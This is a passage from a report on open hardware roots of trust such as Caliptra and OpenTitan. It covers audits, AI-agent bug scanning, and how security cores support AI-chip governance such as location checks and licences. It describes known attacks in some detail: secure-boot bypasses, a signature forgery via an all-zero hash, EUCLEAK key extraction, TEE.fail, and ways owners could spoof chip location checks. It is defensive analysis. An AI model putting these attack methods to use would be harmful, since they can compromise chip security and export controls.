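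Both projects let outsiders read the designs, comment and contribute, but companies that build or buy the chips hold most of the votes. These companies have a strong interest in security and also in cost and schedule. A customer or public agency that wanted a third masking share, for instance, could propose it but not require it.

### The 2023 review of Caliptra's firmware

Microsoft hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review Caliptra a few months before the release of version 1.0. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) describes 30 person-days of work on the ROM code, the first mutable code and the runtime firmware, and reports 26 findings: two high-risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational.

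One of the high-risk flaws could have let a malicious chip run unsigned firmware on Caliptra. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip, using a lock meant to let only one side use it at a time. But Caliptra's ROM code did not check in a single indivisible step that it held the lock, and it could read the circuit's result while the other side held it. The rest of the chip could have hashed a genuine firmware image while Caliptra loaded a malicious one. Caliptra would then have read the genuine image's hash, accepted the signature and run the malicious image. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw because the attacker exploits the gap between checking something and using it.

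The other high-risk flaw affected attestation. One part of the chip could request a new identity and thereby change how Caliptra derived keys for other parts. Caliptra could then issue a certificate for one public key but sign the remote party's challenge with a private key that didn't match it.

Microsoft also asked the reviewers to look for side-channel leakage of the UDS and the secrets derived from it. The reviewers read the code but did not measure power. They found a timing leak that could expose the secret handles that parts of the chip use to refer to their identities. The hardware source code was out of scope, although the reviewers consulted it and briefly checked that the elliptic-curve core rejects invalid points. The review therefore provides no evidence about masking in the cryptographic cores.

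In October 2023, the reviewers retested everything and reported that the project had fixed all the findings, although their table marks one informational finding as "risk accepted". During the retest, they found a new weakness in the defences against glitching. The ROM code reads some critical values twice, so that an attacker has to disturb both. In the compiled program, the second read came a fixed number of clock cycles after the first, so anyone who could time one glitch could also time the other. Within days, the project added another comparison and another delay.

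Kisliakov and colleagues said that adding such software defences to a large code base was like playing whack-a-mole, and recommended hardware sensors as well. They also reported two limits to their review. Caliptra's firmware is written in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, but it contained hundreds of "unsafe" blocks that switch off some of those checks, too many to review in the time available. The firmware also implements an industry standard whose latest draft was available only to Trusted Computing Group members, so the reviewers had to compare public code with an outdated specification.

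The review was part of OCP SAFE, the Open Compute Project's programme for independent security reviews. CHIPS Alliance advertises Caliptra as SAFE-audited for its hardware code, ROM and firmware. Nobody can fail a SAFE review, and NCC Group's *OCP SAFE How To* explains that the programme assures only that a standard review took place. Resistance to physical attack is a separate scope. IOActive (2026), another SAFE reviewer, recommends that scope for roots of trust and describes it as a code review combined with side-channel measurements and fault injection. A buyer who sees the SAFE label should therefore ask which scope the review had. IOActive provides a confidential full report and a short form for publication, but Caliptra's full 71-page firmware report is public, which makes it the most informative review of either project.

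### Checking OpenTitan's masking before fabrication

lowRISC concentrates its checks on the period before fabrication, when a repair costs little. lowRISC uses three methods, each of which can find problems that the others miss.

The engineers start with formal verification, for which they have used Alma or its predecessor since 2020. Alma was also used to check the tag computation in the shared AES core. However, it assumes perfect random numbers.

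PROLEAD, a tool from Ruhr University Bochum, simulates a design's gates on fixed and random inputs and tests statistically whether the distribution of any internal value differs between the two groups. The method resembles TVLA but needs no oscilloscope and has no measurement noise. The simulation can also include the generator that produces the masks.

As the final step, engineers measure the design on an FPGA, once before closing the design and again before fabrication. These measurements are slow and hard to reproduce exactly. lowRISC has found that slight differences in how software configures the FPGA changed the results. Measuring the whole device also seldom reveals which wire is responsible for a leak.

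In 2023, academic researchers studying random generators for masking asked lowRISC whether they could analyse OpenTitan's AES core with PROLEAD. The core passed, but the researchers pointed out a possible weakness in the design of its random generator. lowRISC replaced the generator with one based on Trivium, a small stream cipher, and repeated the experiments before the first production chip went to the factory. The researchers were able to choose OpenTitan as a test case on their own initiative because its source code is public. lowRISC and several research institutes also found and fixed a weakness to fault attacks in the main processor, which runs two copies of its core and compares their outputs.

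Passing these checks does not guarantee that the finished chip is free of leaks. By default, Alma analyses a circuit produced by Yosys, an open synthesis tool, while the chip maker uses its own tools and a foundry's components. To stop those tools from merging shares, lowRISC puts sensitive gates inside wrappers that synthesis is not allowed to optimise. For the AES S-box, OpenTitan's partners also checked the gates that synthesis actually produced. lowRISC does not mention such a check for the rest of the chip, and a gate-level check cannot detect interference between wires in the final layout.

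The setups for Alma and PROLEAD are in OpenTitan's public code, so anyone with a computer can repeat those checks. Access to some of the fault-injection tools requires Silver membership or higher.

### Testing the finished OpenTitan chip

OpenTitan also publishes software for measuring real hardware. Part of it runs on the tester's computer, where it controls the oscilloscope, sends inputs and analyses the traces, while the rest runs on the chip and performs the operation under test. lowRISC counts more than 230 tests. Some test a small step, such as a single KMAC operation, while others test the cryptography library as a product would use it. The software supports both relatively simple power-measurement equipment and high-end oscilloscopes.

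The project automatically runs this software on every proposed code change and compares the output with known answers, which confirms that the tests still work. It does not measure leakage again for each change because that would take far too long.

Fraunhofer AISEC used the framework for the most demanding known tests of OpenTitan, on engineering samples and production chips. The institute etched and milled the packages to reach the silicon, then located the security-critical circuits by the faint light that transistors emit when they switch. It used high-precision side-channel measurements and laser fault injection to examine OTBN, the memories, the main processor and the cryptographic cores.

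Fraunhofer AISEC describes the project as identifying "key security vulnerabilities and hardening measures", but its public summary lists neither. The outcomes it lists are an independent assessment, better test tools and opportunities for further research. The summary gives no trace counts or t-values and does not identify which attacks failed, so readers cannot tell whether extracting an AES key would take a hundred thousand traces or a hundred million.

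Two details could easily mislead a buyer. The laboratory describes its site as certified to EAL7, the highest Common Criteria assurance level, but that certificate covers the laboratory's premises and procedures, not OpenTitan. The laboratory also collaborated on the tests with Google and lowRISC, which supplied expertise and customised test firmware. This help makes the tests more thorough, because the laboratory spends its time on measurements instead of on preparing the chip for testing, but it also means that the laboratory was working alongside the chip's designers.

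lowRISC reports that partners' tests on the actual silicon helped to validate its methods, again without figures. The public tools do allow another laboratory to buy samples and produce its own numbers, provided that it can get chips that accept the test firmware. That would be slower than publishing the existing results, but it would not depend on the permission of anyone who already has them.

### What AI agents found in 2026

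MacDonald and colleagues automated source-code review with MJOLNIR, a system of AI agents for finding bugs in roots of trust. Ordinary bug-finding tools look for crashes, but a root of trust can fail without crashing, for example by obeying a command from a caller with too few privileges. Roots of trust also contain code that looks odd but is deliberate. OpenTitan stores "true" as the hexadecimal number 739 instead of 1, so that one flipped bit cannot turn "false" into "true".

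MacDonald and colleagues therefore give each agent a short description of the project's attackers, secrets and intended countermeasures. The work then proceeds in stages:

- One agent studies the whole project and answers questions from the others.
- Auditing agents examine the source files in parallel and propose bugs.
- Another agent merges duplicates, and a sceptical reviewer rejects proposals that the code does not support.
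- For each surviving bug, an agent writes a test that triggers it in the project's own simulator or test system, without changing the code under test.
- The reviewer examines the test and its output.

Project maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown, security-relevant bugs. Ten were in OpenPRoT, a related project for firmware that protects whole servers.

| Code | Confirmed findings |
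|---|---|
| Caliptra's runtime firmware | 37, from nine scans with three AI models |
| ROM and protocol code for Caliptra's second microcontroller | 9 |
| Caliptra code that derives identities for other parts of the chip | 0 |
| OpenTitan's first changeable boot stage | 3 |
| OpenTitan's top-level hardware code | 5 |
| OpenPRoT | 10 |

There are fewer distinct bugs than findings because several scans of the runtime firmware found the same ones. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, produced 24 of the 37 findings in three scans, and these correspond to about 16 separate issues. Maintainers examined only 12 of the roughly 68 findings from another model, Gemini 4 Argon, and confirmed ten, so the rest probably include more bugs.

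"Security-relevant" is also a broad category that includes code lacking a required countermeasure, even if an attacker would need a further weakness to benefit. When two or more Caliptra maintainers judged the same finding, they agreed only 51% of the time, mainly because one gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug by itself. MacDonald and colleagues settled the 26 disputed cases against the source code and counted 20 as real. The 64 findings are good evidence that the reviewed code still had many defects, but each one would not necessarily let an attacker break in. The details remain secret until the projects have fixed the defects.

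In a separate experiment, MacDonald and colleagues collected 34 security fixes that Caliptra's developers made after March 2026, then scanned the older code to see how many of the underlying problems two models would find. The better model found 17, including all five bugs with a published security advisory. Neither model's final list included any of the seven problems whose fixes only added a layer of protection, most of which concerned secrets left in memory. The agents had identified some of these, but the reviewer rejected them, in two cases because the firmware gives an attacker no direct way to read that memory.

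This matters for side channels because masking and clearing, too, protect against an attacker who has something extra, such as a probe. MJOLNIR can report that a required countermeasure is missing from the code, but it cannot test whether a countermeasure that is present works, because it never runs on a chip or records power traces. Its hardware scan covered OpenTitan's top level, which connects the blocks and holds parts such as the flash controller, but not Adams Bridge or Caliptra's other cryptographic cores.

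Among the 34 fixes, one of the five bugs with an advisory was again a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw that could bypass secure boot, this time through memory outside Caliptra that holds firmware during an update. NCC Group's 2023 review predated the new routes for loading firmware that Caliptra 2 added. Reviews of these projects therefore go out of date quickly. Three root-of-trust projects now run MJOLNIR on proposed changes, and it examined more than 800 in four months.

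### One disclosure from report to repair

In 2025, Saarinen, an outsider working from the public hardware code, reported a flaw in how Adams Bridge signals the result of a signature check. A later repair fixed only part of the problem.

A classic way to defeat secure boot is to let the chip check a bad signature and then glitch the single yes-or-no result. Adams Bridge returns a 64-byte hash instead of a single result bit. During verification, it calculates the hash that should appear at the start of the ML-DSA-87 signature. The firmware compares this hash with the one in the signature and accepts the signature if they match.

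Saarinen ran the public code in a simulator and found that when a signature is malformed enough to make the core stop early, the core returns 64 zero bytes. An attacker could therefore submit such a signature beginning with 64 zero bytes. The firmware would compare those bytes with the core's output, find that they match, and accept the forged signature for any message and any public key.

Caliptra's security team replied on 15 May 2025. It acknowledged the importance of the agreement between hardware and firmware and promised to add a note that verification fails if the hash is all zeros, which it said the ROM and firmware documentation already stated. Developers had added a check for an all-zero hash to the firmware on 21 March. Saarinen does not date his report, so it is unclear whether it prompted the fix. He presented the flaw publicly two weeks after the reply.

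The fix is in the firmware and leaves the core's behaviour unchanged. Anyone who uses Adams Bridge with different firmware has to know about the extra check, which the hardware documentation had not mentioned. Saarinen also pointed out that the new check looked unprotected. An attacker could submit the malformed signature and glitch the comparison with zero, which would bring back the single point of failure that the 64-byte result was meant to remove. He could not demonstrate this because the firmware was unfinished and the core was too large for his usual FPGA board.

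The usual remedy, which Kisliakov and colleagues recommended in 2023, is to repeat the critical check after a random delay. In 2026, Caliptra's developers fixed another gap in the same area, where the firmware had not checked the padding after an ML-DSA signature. The interface between a hardware core and the code that calls it evidently needs as much review as the core and the code themselves.

### A flaw that about 80 evaluations missed

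Closed security chips rely on certification instead of public review, and certification has missed a serious flaw. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed how to extract ECDSA private keys from security chips made by Infineon, one of the largest manufacturers. The flaw had existed for about 14 years, and chips with the affected software had passed about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the others.

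The flaw was in the last part of the signature calculation, where the chip computes the inverse of the secret number k. Infineon used the extended Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly until the remainder is zero. The number of divisions depends on the input. Modulo 13, for example, inverting 5 takes four divisions (13 by 5, 5 by 3, 3 by 2, 2 by 1), while inverting 6 takes two (13 by 6, 6 by 1). The time each division took also varied with the numbers, and a coil near the chip could pick up the differences.

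Infineon had tried to hide k by multiplying it by a random number first, but that number had only 32 bits. An attacker could reconstruct the product from the timing, then find k by trying the possible random numbers. The attacker could then calculate the private key from k with simple arithmetic.

Roche needed a few minutes of measurements on a YubiKey, a widely used login key, and about a day of computation. The basic equipment cost about €10,000. The attacker has to open the plastic case but not the chip's package. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how NCC Group reproduced the attack.

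Developing the attack was much harder than carrying it out. Without source code, Roche had to work out Infineon's algorithm from electromagnetic traces. He bought a programmable smart card with a similar chip, which let him choose the keys. The card could also verify signatures. Infineon had left side-channel protection out of verification because it involves no secrets, so the algorithm was easier to recognise there. The project still took two years, with long pauses, and Roche gave it up at one point.

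He informed Infineon in April 2024, and the company had a working patch by late July. Infineon offered him a chip with the new software, but he declined to test it because he could hardly verify the change without the source code. He left that to the certification laboratories, which see the code. Most affected chips cannot receive the patch and will stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

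EUCLEAK shows that a chip can hold a high-level security certificate for years while vulnerable to a practical attack, even when the evaluators can read the source. A few laboratories had repeatedly examined the code, but apparently none had questioned this step. The case doesn't show that closed chips are generally weaker than open ones. Nobody knows how many flaws those evaluations caught before products shipped, and researchers have had far less time to attack OpenTitan, which reached volume production only in 2025. Roche still recommends using a vulnerable security chip over having none.

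Specialists would probably have found the problem sooner if the code had been public, since they can recognise a variable-time inversion and a 32-bit mask by reading it. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone follows up. The same kind of step in Caliptra's elliptic-curve core produced the unexplained peaks in CHIPS Alliance's own leakage test, which are in the public documentation.

### Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers

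Openness helps defenders most before fabrication. lowRISC could replace OpenTitan's random number generator at little cost because researchers examined it before the chip was made. An attacker who had noticed the same weakness could not have exploited it in chips built from the new design. Both projects develop in public for years before a chip exists, so outsiders' findings mainly help the designers during that time.

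After a chip is fabricated, the balance between the benefits and risks of publishing a fix depends on whether an update can correct the flaw. One of the 34 fixes from 2026 corrects ROM code that failed to lock stored identity keys against overwriting. The new code protects future chips, but publishing it draws attention to the flaw in any chip that contains the old ROM.

Public repair histories create a similar problem for firmware. MacDonald and colleagues found the 34 fixes by reading 295 code changes, and 29 of the fixes had no security advisory. Some of those 29 did not need one because they concerned unfinished features or extra layers of defence. But an attacker can read the same history and look for chips that still run the old version, while an owner who follows only the advisories may see no urgent reason to update. CHIPS Alliance can issue its own vulnerability numbers for Caliptra,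 so it could reduce owners' disadvantage by announcing more of its fixes.

AI agents make it cheap for both attackers and defenders to search open code for bugs. A MJOLNIR scan of Caliptra's runtime firmware cost between about $8 and $180, depending on the model. Defenders can scan before release and fix what they find, but one scan is not enough. In five scans of the same code with the same model, 16 of the 25 issues appeared only once, so an attacker's scan could easily find a bug that the maintainers' scan missed. Defenders keep their advantage only if they scan repeatedly, preferably with several models, and fix bugs before attackers can use them.

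Secrecy slows attackers down. Someone attacking an open design can skip most of the reverse engineering that Roche had to do, which is also why evaluators award points for hidden design information. But the delay protects a design only if it has no serious flaw or its owner finds the flaw first, and Infineon did not find its flaw in 14 years. Secrecy also discourages the independent researchers who would have reported the problem, while a well-funded attacker can pay for two years of work and has no reason to publish.

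The evidence suggests that openness helps catch ordinary design errors, provided that competent people review the code before fabrication. The evidence is less clear for side channels. Public source code lets defenders find combined shares and missing masks, but it also lets attackers prepare their measurements in a simulator. Neither side can learn from the code alone how strongly a finished chip leaks. Attackers who own a chip can measure it and keep the results private, so defenders gain most from openness here when laboratories publish their trace counts, set-ups and failed attacks. OpenTitan has the tools for these measurements, which Fraunhofer AISEC has already carried out.

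## What governance schemes for AI chips need from a root of trust

Proposals for governing AI chips through their own hardware would mostly require a chip to prove where it is, report how much computing it has done, stop working without a current licence, or limit how many other chips it connects to. Each rule needs a root of trust, but the purpose varies. For a location check, the root of trust must keep a secret key from the chip's owner. A licence check can use a public key that anyone may read, as long as the root of trust prevents anyone from replacing it.

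### Location verification

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, advises against relying on GPS because faking its signals can cost as little as $200. It recommends measuring delays instead. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away by fibre. The owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down where the chip could be.

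To support location verification, the root of trust has to hold a secret signing key unique to the chip. Suppose a company extracts the key from a GPU in Malaysia and smuggles the GPU to a banned country. An ordinary computer left in Malaysia can use the stolen key to answer the landmark servers on time, so the GPU appears to still be there.

An undated implementation plan, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, proposes storing the chip's credentials in an on-chip TPM. Most GPUs cannot run the network protocol themselves, so the server's CPU runs it for them. The plan says the CPU should only relay messages that the GPU has signed. The timed replies have to be signed too, because if the GPU signed only to open the connection and the CPU then answered the pings alone, the owner could hand the open connection to a computer near the landmark.

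Signing during the timed exchange adds a delay that makes the chip appear farther away. Caliptra's elliptic-curve core takes almost 2 milliseconds per signature, which adds about 190 kilometres to the apparent distance. A landmark can subtract a constant delay, but ML-DSA signing times vary with the number of attempts each signature needs. The plan's method of taking the fastest of about 20 pings would mostly solve this. If each signature has a 26% chance of succeeding at the first attempt, all 20 would need more than one attempt in only about one in 400 checks.

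The results are precise enough to tell most countries apart. The plan cites research with a median error below 100 kilometres, while Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. Neither figure is precise enough to distinguish neighbouring data centers, and no location check shows who is renting the chip.

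An owner might also cheat without stealing a key. Landmarks usually convert delay to distance using the speed of typical internet routes, which are slower than a direct fibre. If the landmark assumes 50 kilometres per millisecond of round trip and the owner leases a private line that achieves 100, a chip 2,000 kilometres away appears to be 1,000 kilometres away. IAPS considers this a real weakness against well-equipped adversaries, and better side-channel protection would not help with it.

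### Usage reports

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a proposal for a separate processor that checks and enforces rules on an AI chip. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes it as making verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. A report of how much computing the chip did last month is a claim about the past. A claim about the future could rest on attestation, in which the chip proves that it is running firmware that refuses certain jobs and that only signed updates can replace this firmware.

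Like a location check, a usage report needs a secret signing key, but it also needs a trustworthy meter. Caliptra signs measurements that the surrounding chip sends it, so an owner who tampers with the meter can get a valid signature on a false number. The meter and its connection to the root of trust would need protection too.

The owner could also withhold an inconvenient report. Numbering the reports would expose this, since a regulator who receives reports 41, 42 and 45 knows that two are missing. But the counter has to keep its value through a power cut. Fuses can hold the count because the chip can burn each one only once, but a daily report for five years would use up 1,825 of them. Rewritable memory outside the chip is cheaper, but the owner could copy its contents and restore them later, which would set the counter back. Encrypting or signing the contents doesn't prevent this, because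 the old copy is genuine.

### Time-limited licences

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) discusses operating licences that the owner must renew periodically. The licence issuer could sign a message containing the chip's serial number, a licence number and an amount of computing. The root of trust would verify the signature with the issuer's public key, then check that the serial number matches its own and that the licence number is higher than the last one it accepted. It would then count down the allowance and slow or stop the processor at zero.

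Limiting a chip's use by amount of computation is safer than limiting it by number of days. The owner controls the chip's power supply and often its external clock, so a root of trust without its own protected clock cannot measure how long it was off. Under a computation limit, the owner gains no extra computation by slowing the clock.

A chip without permanent rewritable memory could send the issuer a new random number at each start and accept only a licence that includes that number. Old licences would then be useless after a restart, but the chip would need a connection to the issuer every time it started. An owner who could force the random-number generator to repeat an earlier number could reuse the licence issued for it.

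The root of trust also needs to control another circuit, such as the processor's clock. Caliptra's identity and measurement services do not provide this control, so the chip maker would have to add the connection and protect it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of small security blocks into the chip, each of which checks for a current authorisation, so that an attacker could not disable the checks across the whole chip by cutting one wire.

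### Limits on connecting chips

Training a large AI model takes many chips with fast links between them, so a rule could let chips work normally in small groups but not in large ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses verifying how a cluster is set up and limiting how many accelerators can connect. IAPS also mentions a 2023 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues that suggests reducing a chip's interconnect bandwidth. A permanent bandwidth limit built into the circuit needs no key.

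A limit on group size is harder to enforce, because each chip has to identify the chips it is connected to. The issuer has to sign one list for the whole group, and every chip has to reject connections to chips that are not on it. Limiting only the number of partners per chip would not limit the size of the group. For example, if the limit is three chips per group and each chip can connect to any two others, A can connect to B, B to C, C to D and so on indefinitely.

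To enforce the list, each chip would have a secret key to prove its identity to the others, the issuer's public key to check the list, and a switch on its own links. An unlisted device with a stolen secret key could pose as a member of the group and pass data to a much larger cluster, so one extracted key could defeat the limit for every chip in the group.

### Which keys a side channel can expose

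| Rule | What must stay secret | What must only stay unchanged | Other hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | The chip's signing key | Landmarks' public keys, if the chip checks who is asking | None for reporting |
| Usage report | The chip's signing key | Usage total and report number | A protected meter |
| Time-limited licence | Nothing, if the licence uses public-key signatures | Issuer's public key, serial number, last licence number, remaining allowance | A switch that slows or stops the chip |
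| Limit on group size | The chip's identity key | Issuer's public key and the group list | A switch on the links |

The chip checks licences with the issuer's public key, while the private key stays with the issuer, so power analysis of the chip cannot reveal the key needed to forge a licence. An attacker would instead try to overwrite the public key, turn back the counter, or glitch the chip as it compares the signature. The all-zero hash that Saarinen found in Adams Bridge shows how a signature check can go wrong without any key leaking. Fault protection and careful verification code therefore matter more for licences than masking does.

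This advantage disappears if the designer uses a keyed hash such as HMAC to save space. The chip must then hold the same secret that the issuer uses to create licences. The owner could send the chip thousands of invalid licences and record its power draw while it checks each one, which is enough for correlation analysis. If all chips shared the secret, one extraction would let the attacker produce licences for every chip.

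Combining schemes can also bring back the need for secrecy. An issuer might renew a licence only after the chip proves that it is still in a permitted country. The owner could then extract the chip's signing key, use it to answer the location check from a computer in that country, and forward the new, genuine licence to the smuggled chip.

A chip can help protect its secret key by using a public key to check that a genuine landmark signed each challenge before answering it. If the chip signs any random number it receives, the owner can quickly collect 10,000 traces, the number that sufficed against the unprotected version of Adams Bridge. If it answers only landmarks' challenges, the owner has to wait for them. With 20 pings a day from each of five landmarks, collecting 10,000 traces would take 100 days. This works only if the secret key signs nothing else and the owner can't make the chip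 sign the same challenge again.

### When the attacker owns the chip

Ordinary cloud attestation mainly protects chip owners and their customers from others, so the owner usually wants the result to be correct. A customer may distrust the cloud provider, which has physical access to the chips, but a provider that cheats risks its contracts and reputation. IAPS similarly says that weak location checks may be enough for a company that is very worried about being caught, but not for one with a strong incentive to cheat.

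Under a governance rule, the chip's owner may benefit from a false signature. The owner can keep the chip on a bench for months, choose its voltage and temperature, and buy more chips to test. Unlike a supply-chain attacker, the owner doesn't have to pass the chip on in working order.

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) calls it essential that nobody can bypass a device's check, even by "highly sophisticated physical tampering", without making the device permanently inoperable. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calls for protection against state-level adversaries. Caliptra's threat model fits these requirements poorly because it excludes attacks that remove the package lid. OpenTitan's AVA_VAN.5 target, which lets evaluators open the package, comes closer.

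A key that is unique to one GPU is useful to a smuggler only if that GPU still works after the key is extracted. But a company with 10,000 GPUs could destroy ten of them to learn where and when the root of trust leaks information, and then measure the others from outside the package. Opening a package also doesn't necessarily ruin the chip.

How hard a key-extraction attack is to repeat matters as much as how hard it is to develop. If extracting each key took a week on one bench, 1,000 smuggled GPUs would take about 19 years, or about one year with 19 benches. That might deter a small smuggling ring but not a government. A secret shared across chips, or a software flaw that works on every chip, would remove this obstacle.

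Most rules can tolerate some cheating. Export controls still have an effect if a smuggler can disguise a few dozen chips but not tens of thousands. A treaty that limits the largest training runs would need to guard more strictly against coordinated cheating by a single state, which could afford many lab setups for attacking chips. IAPS expects that location checks combined with a central chip registry would make large-scale spoofing impractical for most non-state attackers.

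### Which security core the proposals have in mind

The proposals describe the security hardware by its function. CNAS calls it a security module, the location plan refers to a TPM, and the FlexHEG papers describe a guarantee processor. None of these descriptions names Caliptra or OpenTitan, and there appears to be no detailed public proposal to put governance keys in either.

Both designs would meet some of the requirements. Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG to be open source and auditable. Caliptra already provides a per-chip signing key inside the processor. A discrete chip like Earl Grey would be a riskier place for a location key, because an owner might remove it from the board and leave it in the permitted country while moving the GPU elsewhere. The designers would have to bind the two chips so that neither worked without the other.

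FlexHEG requires more than Caliptra or OpenTitan provides. The memo proposes that decision-makers be able to change the rules without new hardware, so the guarantee processor has to run general-purpose programs and take in many kinds of information. Caliptra could attest to the identity and firmware of a guarantee processor, but it would not replace one.

### The Chip Security Act and NVIDIA's location tool

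The US Chip Security Act would legally require location checks for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). By 4 December it was not yet law but was close to being added to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, approved it on 3 December.

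The Act would not necessarily require a secret key on the chip. The draft allows facility inspections, company attestations or ping-based signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Only the ping-based option would depend on a root of trust, since "attestations" here presumably means statements by companies, not signatures by chips.

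According to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*, the Senate version of the bill gives chip makers 180 days to add location verification. That is far too little time to design a new security core, so the first ping-based checks would have to use keys that current chips already hold, and would inherit any side-channel weaknesses in those chips. Petrie, who used to work on firmware at Intel, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that NVIDIA could add the function without much work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA's H100.

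Within a year of the bill's enactment, the Commerce Department would have to assess stronger protections, including tamper prevention and workload verification, and it could require them up to two years after that. The bill would not require licences that disable a chip. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that bars reading the Act as requiring a kill switch or geofencing.

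The industry's position has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could implement them. NVIDIA's own tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when the company first described it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

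On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require cloud companies outside the US that rent out its GPUs to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, and customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. NVIDIA gave no start date for the requirement.

A program on the server collects measurements from the GPU, which signs them using certificates based on NVIDIA's root of trust. An NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values daily or on request. The program only reads data, so it can report a problem but cannot stop a chip. The signed checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on older Hopper chips, such as the H100.

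NVIDIA's technical description explains how the signatures confirm a GPU's identity and firmware, but not how the tool establishes its location. If the location came from the server's network address or from what the owner entered, a valid signature would prove only that a genuine GPU was running approved firmware somewhere. NVIDIA co-founded Caliptra, but the description does not mention whether the GPU's root of trust contains Caliptra or which side-channel attacks it can withstand.

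## Arguments for and against keeping governance keys in one block

A governance key is a key on which a rule about an AI chip's use or location depends. A chip maker that had to support several rules could keep all their keys in one hardened block, such as Caliptra, or spread them over several blocks or chips. The argument for one block has four premises:

1. A small block can have protections that would cost far too much for a whole accelerator.
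2. Keys in the block never enter memory that the rest of the machine uses.
3. One design gets more review than several competing ones.
4. Each chip has its own keys, so a theft affects only that chip.

Even if all four premises are true, the ones about size and memory are reasons to put every key in a hardened block, but not necessarily the same one. A second block would take up little silicon, since Adams Bridge needs about a tenth of a square millimetre, including its countermeasures and memory. The case for a single block therefore depends mainly on the effort of designing, reviewing and managing a second one.

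### Hardening a small block

Side-channel protection is practical only for small circuits. The countermeasures in Adams Bridge made its logic about six times as large, which hardly matters because the core is tiny. A large AI accelerator already fills most of the area that a factory can print as one chip, so it couldn't even double in size.

*Trusted SILOs* (Waite and ml_sudo, 2025) advises designers to "secure the keep before the walls", meaning the innermost block before the rest of the chip. It argues that if this block resists side channels and glitches by itself, an attacker can't usefully exploit leaks in the chip around it.

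The same work explains that the boundary around such a block is never perfect, because power rails and heat cross from one part of a chip to another. When a block draws current, the supply voltage dips slightly, which shifts the timing of signals elsewhere. Waite and ml_sudo cite experiments that recovered such information from an HDMI port and from a debug interface. Using the debug interface took about five times as long as measuring the power supply directly. In other attacks, software used a processor's voltage and frequency controls to cause errors in protected code. A customer who only rents a GPU might therefore be able to attack its root of trust without touching the hardware. Caliptra's source code can't prevent this coupling, because the chip maker designs the power supply.

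The block also has to stay small, and governance functions would make it grow. MacDonald and colleagues report that Caliptra's runtime firmware already handles over 100 commands from the rest of the chip. They describe a past flaw in which it accepted some commands without checking the caller's privileges or the memory address supplied, which could give an attacker access to arbitrary memory. Licences, usage totals and lists of permitted partners would need more commands. A chip maker could keep only the keys and signature checks in the block and put the rest of each rule's logic outside, but that logic would need its own protection.

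### TEE.fail and keys in shared memory

In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that shows the risk to attestation keys when they pass through ordinary memory. It targeted trusted execution environments, such as Intel's SGX, which isolates single programs, and TDX, which isolates whole virtual machines. The processor encrypts their data before sending it to the memory modules.

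*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes placing a small circuit between a memory module and the server to record the encrypted traffic. The equipment, mostly second-hand, cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup.

They did not have to break the encryption, because it is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without being able to read it. This is enough to attack an elliptic-curve signature, which depends on a secret number k. To save time, the signing program prepares a table of points on the curve and looks up one entry for every few bits of k. With a table of 16 entries, for example, each lookup would depend on four bits, and 64 lookups would cover a 256-bit k. An observer who matches the encrypted lookups to the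 encrypted table learns k and can use it to calculate the private key.

Chuang and colleagues used this method to extract the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to certify its attestation reports, using information from a single signing operation. They could then sign valid-looking SGX and TDX reports for programs that ran without any protection. They also extracted signing keys on AMD's Zen 5 processors from software that always takes the same time to sign. Constant timing didn't protect the keys because the attack relied on which data crossed the bus.

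The attack would not work on a key in Caliptra's vault. The vault, the signing cores and the wires between them are all inside the processor, so neither the key nor the intermediate values of a signature reach the memory modules. The attack is therefore good evidence for keeping governance keys in a dedicated block instead of in a protected program on the server's CPU. Chuang and colleagues did not use power analysis, so their results don't show whether a dedicated block would resist it.

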